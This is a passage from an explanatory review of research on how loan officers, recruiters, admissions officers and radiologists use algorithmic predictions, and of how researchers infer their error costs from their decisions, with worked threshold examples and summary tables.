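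Lee and colleagues conclude that admissions decisions were "largely invariant" to which score the officers saw. That is a fair description of the average difference in percentage points, but so few applicants were admitted that small differences matter. The data can't rule out an increase of about one percentage point, which would raise a typical applicant's chance of admission by a quarter.

The researchers suggest that officers may have given the score little weight, or may have relied on it in general but ignored modest differences. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. If the second is right, the effect could be much larger when scores are further apart. The score may also have added little to what officers knew, because it predicted their own office's decisions from information that was mostly available to them.

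The officers' decisions could not be checked against a correct answer, because the university wanted a varied class as well as strong students, and the score did not predict how anyone would do at college. The result is therefore evidence of how officers respond to a score, but not of whether they were right to disregard it or how they weigh different mistakes.

### Agreement without shared preferences

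The four studies differ in almost every way that might affect how much people rely on an algorithm.

| Study | Who decided | Incentives | Response to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and colleagues | recruiters filling real jobs | targets for filling posts, often for retention | made 22% of possible exceptions |
| Dell'Acqua | professional recruiters in an experiment | bonus for accuracy | followed the 85% algorithm in 74% of cases |
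| Wilson and colleagues | online participants | flat payment of $8.65 | chose both recommended candidates in 85% to 91% of cases under severe bias |
| Lee and colleagues | admissions officers deciding real cases | their ordinary work | admitted 0.4 points more with the higher score |

The online participants had the least at stake, since nobody got or lost a job because of their choices and they earned the same whatever they chose. Most reported little or no experience of hiring. The admissions officers were professionals who answered for real decisions and had essays and recommendation letters to read. The tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that expertise and high stakes protect people from bad advice. The online participants saw outright recommendations and had almost nothing else to separate the candidates, while the officers saw a rough score among many other facts. The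 recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment were professionals with money at stake, and they responded strongly to how accurate they thought the algorithm was.

Even the very high agreement in the online study reveals little about what participants wanted. Let m be the cost of choosing someone who does badly and g the cost of turning away someone who would have done well. A participant has one place left and two candidates, who would do well with probabilities q₁ and q₂. Choosing the first is better if

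(1 − q₁)m + q₂g < (1 − q₂)m + q₁g,

which simplifies to

q₁ > q₂.

The error costs don't affect the choice, just as they don't for child welfare workers with a fixed number of investigations. When the candidates are equally good, a recommendation that raises q₁ from 0.70 to 0.71 is enough to decide between them. A wish to finish within four minutes, or a habit of using the advice to break ties, is also enough to make someone follow the recommendation.

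Participants' answers about themselves support this reading. Their stated beliefs about race and status, and their scores on a test of unconscious associations, didn't help to predict their choices, so people with quite different views about race seem to have followed the same biased advice. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant still changed their choices by 49 percentage points when severe bias went against common stereotypes about race and status, but by only about 4 points when it matched them. The researchers suggest that people notice familiar prejudices more easily than unfamiliar ones.

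Taking the test of unconscious associations before the hiring task seemed to make choices less stereotyped, by about 13 points in some comparisons, but no individual comparison was statistically significant. If the effect is real, the five-minute test changed participants' choices but not necessarily their values. An experiment to measure those values would have to make one candidate clearly better than another and control what participants believed about both.

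## Loan officers

Loan decisions are unusually useful for studying preferences because both kinds of mistake cost money. A lender loses part of the loan by approving someone who defaults, and misses out on interest by rejecting someone who would have repaid. Researchers can put a figure on each mistake and compare the risk threshold a loan officer seems to use with the most profitable one.

Suppose a loan earns G if the borrower repays and loses L if the borrower defaults. The judge's threshold rule applies with the missed profit G in place of D and the loss L in place of R, so lending is profitable when the risk of default is below G / (G + L). If the loan would earn $1,500 or lose $6,000, the lender should accept any risk below 20%. An officer who stops at 10% rejects profitable loans, because a loan with a 10% risk still has an expected profit of $750. The officer acts as if a default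 were nine times as bad as rejecting a borrower who would have repaid, although it is only four times as bad.

A bank can measure the profit or loss from a loan officer's decisions, but there is no comparable monetary figure for a night in jail. Profits can show that the officer's risk threshold is unprofitable, but not why the officer uses it. The officer may mistake a 10% risk for a 20% one, or may judge risk correctly but have different interests from the bank's, since the bank sees every default but doesn't learn which rejected applicants would have repaid.

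Lenders also set the interest rate. If a higher rate raises the profit on the same loan to $2,500, the threshold rises to 29%, so an officer's attitude to risk can show up in the rate as well as in the decision to lend. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology company, found that among borrowers paying the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white ones and women slightly less often than men. Other things being equal, loans at the same rate were therefore not equally profitable, and comparing approval rates would not have revealed this.

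### When officers add profit

A small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, relied on loan officers alone until 2020 and on an algorithm alone from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought officers back to make the final decisions. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so it could no longer charge very risky borrowers enough to cover their risk. The company also wanted more customers whose records contain little information about them.

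*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,490 loans that 24 loan officers at one company approved in 2024. An algorithm uses over 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company then assigns the application to an officer at random. The officer talks online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee handling the application, and can change any of the terms. The algorithm had recommended rejecting about 61% of the loans that officers approved.

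| Average per loan | Algorithm | Officer |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | CNY 126,947 | CNY 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | CNY 12,109 (estimated) | CNY 13,153 |

Officers lent more money than the algorithm proposed, at lower interest rates and for longer. The researchers estimate that the officers' terms earned CNY 1,044 more per loan than the algorithm's would have. The average gain was only 0.21% of the amount lent, and the officers' changes reduced profit on 43% of the loans.

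The officers' average advantage over the algorithm depends heavily on what the company would have done with the money for loans the algorithm rejected. Chen and colleagues assume that it would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate, which lowers the algorithm's average rate from 18.15% to 16.39%. An earlier version of the analysis instead used the high rates that the algorithm suggested for the borrowers it rejected. If those rates raised the algorithm's profit in proportion, they would add about CNY 1,300 per loan, which is more than the officers' advantage. The newer assumption is more sensible, because a company that followed the algorithm would not have made those loans. Still, the result is weak evidence that officers help on average, because changing this one assumption could reverse it.

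The officers also lent 27% more to earn 9% more, so they made less profit per yuan lent. The estimate assumes that borrowers would have drawn less under the algorithm's smaller credit limits, and that the company would have earned nothing on the difference. The second assumption is reasonable if the company has money to spare, but not if it could have lent the difference to other people. The estimate also assumes the same defaults under both sets of terms, so it leaves out any benefit from the algorithm rejecting a borrower who later failed to pay. This omission matters less here than it would elsewhere, because the company pursues its debtors hard, sometimes by contacting their relatives, and usually recovers the principal.

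The selective labels problem is also severe. Privacy law forbids the company from keeping information on rejected applicants, so the data exclude everyone an officer turned down. The company told the researchers that officers rarely reject applicants whom the algorithm approves, but the data can't show any profit lost when they do.

Chen and colleagues are more interested in when officers add profit than in how much they add on average. Their slides report how the officers' contribution, in percentage points of the amount lent, varied with the loan's circumstances.

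| Circumstance | Difference in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|
| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | +0.46 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +0.44 |
| Officer wrote long comments | +0.37 |
| Loan approved around a national holiday | −0.39 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in approvals | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same place | −1.00 |
| Borrower also had loans from other lenders | −1.47 |

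The top three rows suggest that loan officers have useful private information. For example, one borrower looked risky because of a pending lawsuit, but the officer found out that the borrower was the plaintiff.

The hometown result could come from favouritism or from misplaced trust in people from home. A change in incentives helps to separate the two. In July 2024 the company began to evaluate officers on how many loans they approved and how many of those defaulted, with equal weight on each. The loss associated with a shared hometown then shrank from 1.57 points to 0.31. This drop suggests that some of the leniency was favouritism, which officers reduced once defaults counted against them. A belief that people from home are reliable should not disappear when the bonus formula changes, though officers may have started to check such beliefs more carefully.

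Under the new policy, however, the loss associated with lagging behind colleagues grew from 0.60 to 0.94 points, and officers started to do worse at the busiest hours of the day. These findings compare one half of the year with the other, without a control group, so changes in the market could also have contributed.

The largest loss in the table is the hardest to interpret. The earlier version of the study attributed it to officers' cognitive limits, since borrowers with several loans are complicated cases. The newer version treats it as evidence of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. The profit figures are consistent with both explanations, so they can't show whether officers were overwhelmed and judged borrowers less accurately than the algorithm or had a motive of their own, such as proving that the company still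 needs loan officers. Even when it accounted for borrowers having several loans, the researchers' model explained only about 2% of the variation in officers' contributions, so most of what makes an override good or bad remains unknown.

### What a reviewer's interest rate reveals

An interest rate shows how far a reviewer moved from the algorithm's assessment, whereas a yes-or-no decision shows only which side of a threshold a borrower falls on. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) studies how human reviewers changed the algorithm's rates at LendingClub, an American platform that matched borrowers with investors. The algorithm assigned each borrower a rate, and the company randomly selected some borrowers for human verification even when they did not need it. The paper compares verified and unverified borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles, using data from 2007 to 2020.

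Verified borrowers paid significantly higher rates, and the increases predicted defaults beyond what the algorithm's rate predicted. Because a higher rate can itself cause a default by making the loan harder to repay, Woo and colleagues studied rate changes caused by a 2016 shock to LendingClub's funding, which were unrelated to individual borrowers' risk. They concluded that the reviewers had mainly identified existing risk rather than caused defaults by raising rates.

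To explain the increases, they propose that reviewers minimise an asymmetric loss, which means that charging too little is not as bad as charging too much, or the reverse. A simple version shows what such a model can recover. Let ρ be the rate that would exactly compensate for a borrower's risk. The reviewer doesn't know ρ and sets a rate r. Each percentage point by which r is too low costs the reviewer a, and each point by which it is too high costs b. Raising r slightly saves a if ρ is above r and costs b if ρ is below it, so the reviewer stops raising it when

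a × P(ρ > r) = b × P(ρ < r),

which gives

P(ρ < r) = a / (a + b).

A reviewer who considers undercharging three times as bad as overcharging will therefore choose a rate that they believe has a 75% chance of being high enough. The model recovers this preference as the ratio a:b, which plays the same role as the relative weight of the two types of error in a yes-or-no decision.

Inferring a reviewer's preferences from their choices requires knowing what the reviewer believed. Suppose the algorithm sets a rate of 12% and the reviewer raises it to 13%. In the table, the reviewer considers every rate within a range equally likely to be right.

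| Reviewer's range for the right rate | Perceived chance that 13% is enough | Implied a:b |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 14% | 75% | 3:1 |
| 8% to 16% | 62.5% | 5:3 |
| 11% to 15% | 50% | 1:1 |

The first two reviewers agree with the algorithm on average and add a margin for safety. The second is less sure of the risk than the first, so a milder dislike of undercharging produces the same increase. The third has no special dislike of undercharging but thinks the borrower is riskier than the algorithm predicts. To measure a:b, a researcher must therefore assume that the reviewer is right about both the average risk and how uncertain it is.

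The default records help only with the average. If a one-point increase goes with extra risk worth 0.6 points, the other 0.4 could equally be a safety margin or exaggerated pessimism. Woo and colleagues attribute the reviewers' caution to fear of personal consequences, uncertainty about the algorithm or algorithm aversion. Only the first clearly depends on how bad each mistake is for the reviewer.

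They also argue that the reviewers improved on the algorithm by processing the same information differently, but this is doubtful because verification could produce new facts. According to an article published by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, LendingClub staff contacted employers to confirm that applicants had the jobs they claimed. The article also cites a 2010 case study in which half of the pre-approved borrowers who needed verification dropped out at this stage because they did not reply or gave too little information. People with something to hide are probably more likely to drop out, so even if LendingClub chose whom to verify at random, the verified borrowers who got loans may have differed from the unverified ones in ways their credit profiles did not show.

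### Calibrated coarsening

If officers misuse a precise prediction, a vaguer one may help them. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) propose replacing an exact score with a few ranges whose boundaries depend on what the decision maker should do. A bank might tell an officer only that an applicant's predicted chance of repayment is above 50%, not that it is 63%. The officer still makes the decision, and what the bank says is true.

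The bank first puts a value on each kind of mistake, which determines how likely repayment must be for a loan to be worthwhile. The required probability is 50% if the mistakes are equally bad, and 80% with the $1,500 profit and $6,000 loss from the earlier example. The bank then converts the algorithm's output into accurate probabilities and finds the score at which someone who knew nothing else would switch from denying to approving. It uses that score as the boundary between two ranges, and the officer sees only which range an applicant is in. If the bank has records of how individual officers respond to different boundaries, it can later adjust the boundary for each of them.

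Coarsening works by moving officers' beliefs away from the threshold when they would otherwise be on the wrong side of it. Suppose the algorithm already takes account of everything the officer knows, so the best policy is to approve whenever the score is above 50%. The officer doesn't realise this and averages the score with a personal estimate. Applicants above 50% have an average score of 80%, and those below have an average of 20%. An officer who sees only whether the score is above or below 50% uses the average for that range in place of the exact score.

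| Exact score | Officer's own estimate | Belief and decision with exact score | Belief and decision with range | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 45%, deny | 55%, approve | approve |
| 40% | 66% | 53%, approve | 43%, deny | deny |
| 95% | 15% | 55%, approve | 47.5%, deny | approve |

The range corrects the officer's mistakes about the first two applicants but causes a new one about the third, because it hides that applicant's excellent score. Coarsening therefore helps only if cases like the first two are more common than cases like the third.

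Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if an officer misinterprets the exact score and the bank knows the officer's own estimate in each case, some pair of ranges will always do better than the score. Banks rarely know these estimates, so there is no such guarantee in practice. The boundary described above is approximately the best single choice if small changes to it would not affect who follows the message, and if those who follow it have much the same private information as those who don't. An officer with strong evidence about an applicant will ignore the message either way.

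The researchers tested the method on 150 American loan officers, underwriters and processors, with an average of 12 years' experience. The analysis covers 149 of them. Each decided on 50 real applications to the lender Home Credit. All the applications came from people who had received loans, so the researchers knew who had repaid on time. This avoids the selective labels problem within the experiment, although applicants Home Credit had rejected might have been harder to assess.

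The specialists earned $0.10 for each correct decision, whether it was an approval or a denial. They made ten decisions in each of five conditions, in random order. In one condition they saw no algorithmic score, and in another they saw the exact score. In the other three they learned only whether the score was above a threshold, which was 30%, 50% or 70% depending on the condition.

| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
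|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| Exact score | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30% | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50% | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70% | 66.6% |

The 50% boundary, which the theory recommended, beat the exact score by 4.0 percentage points (standard error 1.7). The gap was 2.9 points after the researchers adjusted for differences between applications. The other two boundaries did no better than the exact score, so vagueness alone doesn't help. Specialists also decided about three seconds faster with the 50% boundary than with the exact score.

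The improvement is useful, but decisions could still have been much more accurate. Approving everybody would have been right 66% of the time, almost as often as the specialists were without help, and always following the algorithm would have been right 82% of the time. The 50% boundary closed about a third of the gap between accuracy with the exact score and that 82%, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 40%.

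Because the payment made the two mistakes equally bad, a specialist who wanted the bonus should have approved anyone more likely than not to repay. The researchers also asked specialists to estimate each applicant's chance of repayment, and most approved applicants they put above 50% and denied those below. Their errors therefore came mainly from their beliefs, especially from giving too much weight to their own reading of the application. A researcher who saw only the decisions and assumed accurate beliefs could have mistaken these errors for an unusual attitude to risk.

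But the specialists may have brought some real preferences with them. When they could choose their own boundary, many chose one above 50%. Dreyfuss and Hoong link this to a professional habit of looking for clearly good applicants. That habit would make sense in ordinary lending, where a default usually costs more than a missed customer.

It is less clear why the 50% message worked. Dreyfuss and Hoong attribute this to corrected beliefs, but "above 50%" is also close to a recommendation to approve, and in Kentucky a recommendation seemed to change how judges weighed mistakes. The effect may also depend on the task. Dreyfuss and Hoong note that Agarwal and colleagues found no benefit from coarsening in an experiment with online fact-checkers. In both experiments the stakes for each decision were small, and loan officers who interview applicants may know more than the algorithm.

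Fitting the boundary to each person might work better than using a single one. The researchers used a statistical model of past decisions to estimate that about 45% of the specialists would do better with a different boundary, and that assigning each person the best one would add 2.5 points to average accuracy. They have not yet tested this on new decisions.

### Showing the algorithm's reasons

A lender can explain a prediction instead of simplifying it. *The Power of Disagreement*, by Tian Lu and colleagues, reports a field experiment that varied whether loan evaluators could see the factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. An ASU News article, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, describes evaluators as "encouraged to critically evaluate" the advice. Lu explains in the article that the experiment encouraged this by disclosing the algorithm's reasons, rather than by telling evaluators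 to disagree more.

Evaluators who saw the algorithm's reasons chose better cases to override, though they did not override it much more often. They were most likely to improve a decision when the reasons seemed to contradict each other. For instance, if the algorithm rejected an applicant while highlighting mostly favourable facts, an evaluator would have grounds to review the case. Evaluators who disagreed with the algorithm too often made worse decisions, because it was usually right.

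The corrections reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing the number of approved borrowers who defaulted. If defaults did not in fact increase, the lender was better off however it weighed wrongful rejections against defaults. As with the mid-Atlantic judges, override rates alone would not have shown who decided better. The result also doesn't show how the evaluators themselves weighed the two mistakes, because better information would have helped them under a wide range of weights.

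An explanation can only help people who read it. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) tested whether people want to know an algorithm's reasons when those reasons might be discriminatory. In the experiment, 2,512 online participants decided on real $10,000 loans for unemployed borrowers. Each pair of borrowers included one whom the algorithm gave less than a 10% chance of default and one whom it gave more than 90% (Rand, 2026, *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*). Participants could follow the algorithm and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and fund both.

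The experiment randomised whether a participant's bonus depended on repayment. Some participants always saw an explanation of the scores, some never did, and others could choose whether to open it. The explanation could show that the algorithm had penalised a borrower for being female or not white. Participants who learned this were more likely to override the algorithm and fund both borrowers, although the algorithm's advice was more profitable.

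In *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, about 80% of participants who had the choice looked at the risk scores, but only about 45% opened the explanation. Participants whose pay depended on repayment were more eager than the others to see the scores. But when they knew that the explanation might involve race and gender, they were about ten percentage points more likely than the others to leave it unopened.

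Avoiding the explanation makes most sense for someone who wants the bonus but would feel bad about knowingly profiting from discrimination. Not reading it lets them follow the algorithm with a clearer conscience, which Chan calls wilful ignorance. Someone who cared only about the bonus could have read the explanation and still funded the safer borrower, while someone who cared only about fairness would have wanted to read it.

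The participants with money at stake may instead have seen no point in reading further once they had seen two such different risks. Chan checked this with a version that replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an irrelevant detail. The registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), specified whether the borrower's phone number was odd or even. If the paid participants were simply uninterested in explanations, they should have skipped this one more often too, but the gap between the two groups almost disappeared. This is good evidence that the subject of the explanation mattered, though it accounts only for the ten-point gap. More than half of those with a choice left the explanation closed, and many of them may just have wanted to finish.

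This result makes it harder to infer preferences from loan decisions. A participant who funds only the safer borrower without opening the explanation may seem not to mind discrimination, but might have funded both borrowers after reading it. Telling someone why a score is high can change how they feel about acting on it, even if their estimate of the risk stays the same. An exclusion restriction that explanations affect only beliefs about risk would therefore fail here.

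People may also choose not to see an explanation because they misjudge its value. Chan's second experiment removed the conflict over fairness. Participants considered a borrower whom the algorithm had labelled high risk, perhaps because of a two-year gap in employment. They said how much they would pay to find out whether the gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

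With this private information, participants would pay 25.6% less for the explanation, although it should have been worth more to them. If the gap had caused the label, the label was probably wrong, and if something else had caused it, they had reason to take the label seriously. The amount they would pay rose, by 23.7%, only when the experiment guided them through this reasoning. Loan officers who know something the algorithm doesn't may therefore pass up an explanation that would show them when to override it, even when they have no moral reason to avoid the explanation.

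## Separating beliefs from error costs: radiologists and controlled experiments

Records of loans, arrests and job applications show what people decided but not what they believed, so inferring error costs from them requires an assumption about those beliefs. In medicine, researchers have come closer to avoiding this assumption, because they can show a doctor an old X-ray and ask how likely the patient is to be ill.

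If missing a disease carries a loss of M and a false alarm carries a loss of F, a doctor following the threshold rule acts when the perceived risk is above F/(F + M).

### What diagnoses and missed cases reveal

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied how radiologists in American veterans' hospitals diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. According to SIEPR, the Stanford institute where two of them are senior fellows, they analysed more than 4 million potential cases. Patients were assigned to radiologists quasi-randomly. The researchers counted a case as missed if the radiologist did not diagnose pneumonia but the patient turned out to have it within days.

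The records don't show how many of the diagnosed patients actually had pneumonia, which is another selective labels problem. Comparing radiologists avoids part of this problem. Suppose three radiologists each read X-rays from 100 patients, and an unknown number s in each group of 100 have pneumonia.

| | Diagnosed | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist X | 20 | 8 | 28 − s |
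| Radiologist Y | 30 | 4 | 34 − s |
| Radiologist Z | 30 | 10 | 40 − s |

Whatever s is, Z misses two more cases than X and raises 12 more false alarms. Z is therefore less accurate than X, and no difference in error costs can explain that. Y misses four fewer cases than X but raises six more false alarms. Y may be as skilled as X but more afraid of missing a case, or the two may also differ in skill.

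If all radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in caution, those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases. In the data, those who diagnosed more patients tended to miss more cases, so skill must vary too.

Skill also affects how often a radiologist should diagnose a disease. Suppose 20 of every 100 patients have pneumonia, and two radiologists both consider a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm, so they diagnose anyone whose risk is above 10%. One reads X-rays perfectly and diagnoses the 20 patients who have pneumonia. The other can learn nothing from an X-ray, sees a 20% risk in everyone and diagnoses all 100. They weigh the two errors identically, but anyone who looked only at their diagnosis rates would think the second was far more afraid of missing a case.

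To estimate the error costs, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu use a structural model, which specifies how each decision is made. In the model, the radiologist sees a noisy signal of the severity of the patient's condition, and both the signal and the severity follow bell curves. Skill is how closely the signal tracks the severity, and the radiologist diagnoses pneumonia when the signal passes a cutoff. Given an estimate of s, the researchers can work out each radiologist's skill and cutoff from the radiologist's diagnosis rate and miss rate. They then convert the cutoff into a ratio of error costs by assuming that radiologists know how common pneumonia is and how skilled they are, and choose the best cutoff given both.

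They estimate that radiologists consider a missed case worse than a false alarm, and that less skilled radiologists sensibly diagnose more patients as a result. Differences in skill can explain 39% of the variation in diagnoses and, according to SIEPR, nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases.

The finding that radiologists differ in skill requires little more than the assumption that their patients are comparable, but the estimates of their error costs depend on all of the model's assumptions. A radiologist who wrongly believes that pneumonia is very common will diagnose it in more people, and this will appear in the model as a greater fear of missing a case.

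### Below the accuracy curve

Another way to judge a doctor's skill is to compare the doctor with an algorithm's ROC curve. The curve plots the share of ill patients the algorithm flags against the share of healthy patients it flags, at each possible threshold. The usual argument is that a doctor whose own rates fall below the curve could have caught more ill patients with the same number of false alarms.

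Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, warn that doctors can look less accurate than an algorithm when they are pooled, simply because they weigh errors differently. If several doctors are as accurate as the algorithm but use different thresholds, each doctor's error rates lie on the algorithm's ROC curve, but their average lies below it because the curve bows upward.

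The same arithmetic applies to a single doctor who weighs errors differently for different patients. Suppose 300 patients fall into three equal groups with risks of 10%, 30% and 60%, so that 100 are ill and 200 are healthy. Half the patients in each group are frail. The doctor knows every patient's risk exactly. For frail patients, the doctor considers a missed case 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and so treats those with a risk above 5%. For the others, the doctor considers the two errors equally bad, and so treats those with a risk above 50%.

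| | Ill patients treated | Healthy patients treated |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 80 of 100 (80%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Algorithm with a cutoff of 20% for everyone | 90 of 100 (90%) | 110 of 200 (55%) |

The algorithm does better on both measures, so the doctor is below the curve. But the algorithm misses ten ill patients, all in the lowest risk group, and five of them are frail. If a false alarm costs 1, the algorithm's errors cost 110 + 5 × 19 + 5 × 1 = 210 by the doctor's standards. The doctor's errors cost only 120 + 20 = 140, because the 20 ill patients the doctor misses are all robust. The doctor would fail the test despite having predicted perfectly and chosen well.

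Feng and colleagues rule this possibility out by assuming that each doctor applies one threshold to all patients, though thresholds may differ between doctors. They compare doctors with an algorithm that predicts abnormal births from checkups that China offers to couples planning a pregnancy. After accounting for the small number of cases per doctor, they conclude that the algorithm outperforms 46.1% of the doctors. Replacing those doctors' diagnoses with the algorithm's in a separate set of cases raised the share of abnormal births detected by 46.6% and lowered the rate of false alarms by 10.1%.

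Some of these doctors surely predicted badly. Doctors who had worked only in township clinics were more likely to fall below the curve than those who had worked only in county hospitals (51.2% compared with 39.8%), which is consistent with a difference in training or equipment. But the single-threshold assumption is stronger than the one in Rambachan's test of New York judges, which allows error costs to vary with some recorded characteristics.

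### Asking radiologists for probabilities

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked for beliefs directly. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read old chest X-rays from 324 patients at Stanford's hospitals. For each possible condition, the radiologists moved a slider to show how likely the patient was to have it. Unless they had ruled the condition out, they also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

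In the experiment, radiologists saw X-rays alone, with an algorithm's predicted probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Some radiologists read the same X-rays under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers.

If a radiologist gives both a probability and a decision for the same patient, a researcher can find the threshold without assuming that the probability is right. Judges A and B from the opening example made the same decisions, but if someone had asked them for the probability for a defendant at the switching point, A would have answered 0.40 and B 0.25, which would have made their different error costs obvious.

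Real decisions don't switch at one exact point, so Agarwal and colleagues fit a curve to them. If p is the probability a radiologist reports, then

log odds of recommending follow-up = β₀ + β × log[p/(1 − p)].

At the threshold, the radiologist is equally likely to recommend follow-up or not, so the left-hand side is zero. Solving for the odds at that point gives

F/M = exp(−β₀/β).

For example, if β₀ = 1.4 and β = 2, F/M is exp(−0.7), or about 0.5, so a missed case is about twice as bad as a false alarm and the threshold is about 33%. A larger β means that decisions respond more sharply to risk.

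The table shows the estimates for the experiment's two main medical conditions, a cloudy area in the lungs and an abnormality of the heart or the middle of the chest. The thresholds are calculated from the ratios.

| | F/M | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 0.27 | 21% |
| Median | 0.49 | 33% |
| Upper quartile | 1.26 | 56% |

Two radiologists who agree that a patient has a 40% risk could therefore easily disagree about follow-up without either misreading the X-ray.

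These are some of the most direct estimates of error costs available, but no patient's care depended on the answers, and, as noted in the instructions, one doctor doesn't usually make both the diagnosis and the treatment decision. Some radiologists could earn a $120 bonus for accurate probabilities, but not for good recommendations. If the slider is a noisy measure of what radiologists believe, the estimate of β will be too low and the threshold will be wrong. The ratios also depend heavily on the condition, and the median F/M across all conditions in the study is 1.5, which would mean that a false alarm is worse than a missed case.

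### Too little weight and double counting

The algorithm was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their reported probabilities 18% closer to the algorithm's but did not improve their accuracy on average. Clinical histories, however, reduced their average error by 4%, so radiologists normally have useful information that this algorithm lacks.

The average combines two opposite effects. Predictions helped when the algorithm was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. A radiologist who understood the predictions correctly would not do worse with them in any range, because they could always ignore them. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists made mistakes in combining the predictions with their own information.

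They measure these mistakes with a formula for how a radiologist's odds change:

new odds = (own odds)^d × (strength of the algorithm's evidence)^b.

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the algorithm's prediction would be if the patient had the condition than if not. A perfect reasoner has b = d = 1 and judges that strength after leaving out anything already learned from the X-ray. The radiologists behaved as if b were 0.26 and d were 0.88, so they gave the algorithm much less weight than their own opinion. The formula also fitted their answers far better on the assumption that they treated the algorithm's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same image.

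Suppose 20% of patients have a condition. A radiologist estimates one patient's risk at 10%, and the algorithm predicts 50%. The algorithm's prediction raises the odds from the base rate of 1/4 to 1, a factor of 4. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's new odds are (1/9)^0.88 × 4^0.26, or about 0.21, which is a risk of 17%.

| What lies behind the algorithm's prediction | Correct risk | Radiologist's new estimate |
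|---|---|---|
| Evidence unrelated to what the radiologist noticed | 31% | 17% |
| A shadow that the radiologist has already examined and correctly discounted | 10% | 17% |

The same response is too weak in the top row and too strong in the bottom row, where the radiologist counts the shadow twice. Underweighting alone could not make a radiologist worse off, because the radiologist would still move in the right direction, just not far enough. Double counting can make a radiologist worse off, which explains the harm done by uncertain predictions.

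The double counting is better established than the amount of underweighting. When the researchers first corrected each radiologist's probabilities to match how often the condition was present, the estimates of b and d became nearly equal, at 0.60 and 0.64. Much of the apparent distrust of the algorithm may therefore come from how radiologists use a probability scale. The model with double counting still fitted best after this correction. Because most of these conditions have no definitive test, the researchers counted a condition as present if five experienced chest specialists, on average, thought it more likely than not. The main results held under several other definitions.

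Agarwal and colleagues recommend giving most cases either to the algorithm alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its predictions. The right division depends on error costs. For cloudy areas in the lungs, they calculate that the algorithm should handle almost every case if a missed case costs less than $100, given that a radiologist's reading costs about $10. If a missed case is costly enough, radiologists should be involved in about half the cases, mostly without seeing the algorithm's predictions.

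### Inferring the threshold from choices

Asking people for probabilities takes time, and they may not answer accurately. Inverse decision theory is a method for inferring error costs from choices alone when the researcher knows the true risks. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows when this is possible and how many choices it takes.

Laidlaw and Russell need to recover only the decision threshold, c = F/(F + M). They calculate the risk in each case and look for any value of c that separates the cases where the person acted from those where they didn't.

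They use the example of an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat each of six patients for a heart attack.

| Risk of a heart attack | Decision |
|---|---|
| 0% | send home |
| 4% | send home |
| 8% | send home |
| 12% | treat |
| 30% | treat |
| 100% | treat |

The threshold is between 8% and 12%, so the doctor considers a missed heart attack between 7.3 and 11.5 times as bad as a needless treatment. Nearly all the information about this ratio comes from the two patients with intermediate risks. The doctor would treat a patient with a 100% risk and send home one with a 0% risk whatever the error costs were, so observing more such patients would not narrow the range.

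Laidlaw and Russell prove this in general. The number of decisions needed to estimate c to within ε is proportional to 1/(p_c × ε), where p_c measures how common cases near the threshold are. Halving either the margin of error or the frequency of close cases doubles the number of decisions needed. If every case is clear, p_c is zero and no number of decisions is enough. Uncertainty therefore makes people's motives easier to infer, because only a doubtful case forces someone to choose which mistake to risk.

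The method can also tolerate some kinds of bad decision making. Suppose another doctor pays attention to chest pain but ignores a blood test.

| Patient | True risk | Average risk given chest pain alone | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain, positive test | 35% | 15% | treat |
| Chest pain, negative test | 5% | 15% | treat |
| No chest pain, positive test | 12% | 3% | send home |
| No chest pain, negative test | 2% | 3% | send home |

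This doctor's choices don't fit any single threshold on the true risks, because the doctor treated someone with a risk of 5% and sent home someone with a risk of 12%. But a researcher who knows that the doctor ignores the test can use the third column instead, and finds a threshold between 3% and 15%. Laidlaw and Russell show that c is recoverable in such cases. It can also be recovered when the researcher doesn't know which facts the person ignores, provided that the possible ways of deciding meet a smoothness condition.

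In both cases, the theory assumes that the person makes the best use of the facts they consider. The doctor in the table may overlook the blood test but must correctly believe that patients with chest pain have an average risk of 15%. The theory does not cover a doctor who thinks the average is 30%.

### Why choices alone are not enough

Bayes' rule makes it easy to see why, as Martin and Marx showed, choices alone can't separate preferences from prior beliefs, meaning what someone believes before seeing the evidence in a case. Suppose a doctor starts with some prior odds that a patient is ill and then sees evidence of strength L. The doctor acts when

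prior odds × L > F/M,

which is the same as

L > (F/M) / prior odds.

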